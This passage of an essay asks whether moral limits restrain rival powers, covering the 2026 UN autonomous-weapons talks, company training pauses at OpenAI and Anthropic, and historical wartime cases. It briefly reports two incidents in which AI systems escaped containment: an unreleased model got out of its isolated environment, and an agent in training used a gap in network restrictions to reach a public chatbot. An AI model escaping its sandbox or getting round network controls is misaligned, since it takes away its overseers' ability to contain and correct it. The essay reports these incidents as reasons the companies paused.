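Great powers have agreed on very little that would limit military AI. A United Nations conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to work on a possible agreement about autonomous weapons by 2028, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026.

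According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. Campaigners said most countries supported work towards a treaty, and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The conference decides by consensus among the 128 countries that have ratified its parent convention, so any one of them can stop a decision.

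The countries that want strict rules are mostly not the ones that lead in building the weapons, which is roughly what a realist would predict. Carr would add that Austria gives up little by accepting a ban. But the United States and Russia stayed in the talks and accepted two more years of work on a text, though this may be a way of delaying it. Neither said that morality was irrelevant to the subject. A text that forbids a weapon one of them already has and wants to keep would be a better test.

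In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a smaller sign of cooperation, but it passes none of the tests for moral restraint because both governments gain from a hotline.

### The company pauses of 2026

The clearest examples of slowing down in the AI race come from companies. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Within five months, two of the leading companies had each slowed down alone, at least briefly.

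OpenAI acted first, pausing frontier training in August and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the incident involving Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules.

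OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model could not do this. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and said it would not resume until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

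On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that he said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

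The delay may have slowed Anthropic less than that suggests. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The group estimates that doing this throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

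Commenters on the LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, disagreed about what the delay meant. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to other work anyway. Another replied that it was also making sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. Neither company's internal records are public, so outsiders have to rely on the reasons the companies gave. Those reasons mix concern for others with self-interest, since a stolen model or an agent that escapes again would hurt the company too.

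Anthropic's refusal to drop its last two limits for the Pentagon is better evidence of moral restraint than either company's pause. Anthropic lost its government business by refusing, and other companies accepted the terms it had rejected.

Unlike rival states, OpenAI and Anthropic operate under a government that can protect them from one another, and neither risks invasion if it falls behind. When one company pauses for six weeks, the others carry on, so the United States loses little ground to China. A government that stopped all its laboratories would take a larger risk. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland disagrees and wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and seek an agreement with China. But he expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, and he thinks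 the American lead is much shorter than that. No company or government has yet tried restraint on that scale.

### Which prediction survives

The claim that moral limits never restrain rival powers is false. Truman had moral objections to using the bomb even when he had no nuclear retaliation to fear, and Eisenhower found that other people's objections constrained him. The evidence fits a narrower prediction much better, that leaders tend to break moral limits when they believe that doing so would bring a large military gain, that their country is in grave danger and that nothing else will work. The British decisions of 1940 to 1942 fit this prediction well, but the Soviet germ weapons programme fits it less well because the Soviet Union was in no immediate danger. Secrecy and distrust seem to have been enough for Soviet leaders to break the limits.

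Three cases and a handful of surveys are too little evidence for a more precise conclusion. For AI, they suggest that governments will probably keep limits that require little sacrifice, such as leaving nuclear launch decisions to people, and will find it much harder to keep limits on training if they think a decisive advantage is within reach. Fearon argues that this belief could be mistaken. Leaders who dropped it would have less reason to break the limits.

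Even if states had broken every moral limit, that would not show they were entitled to do so. A realist could have predicted that the Soviet Union would cheat on a treaty without inspections, but the Soviet government still had a duty to tell the families in Sverdlovsk what had killed their relatives.
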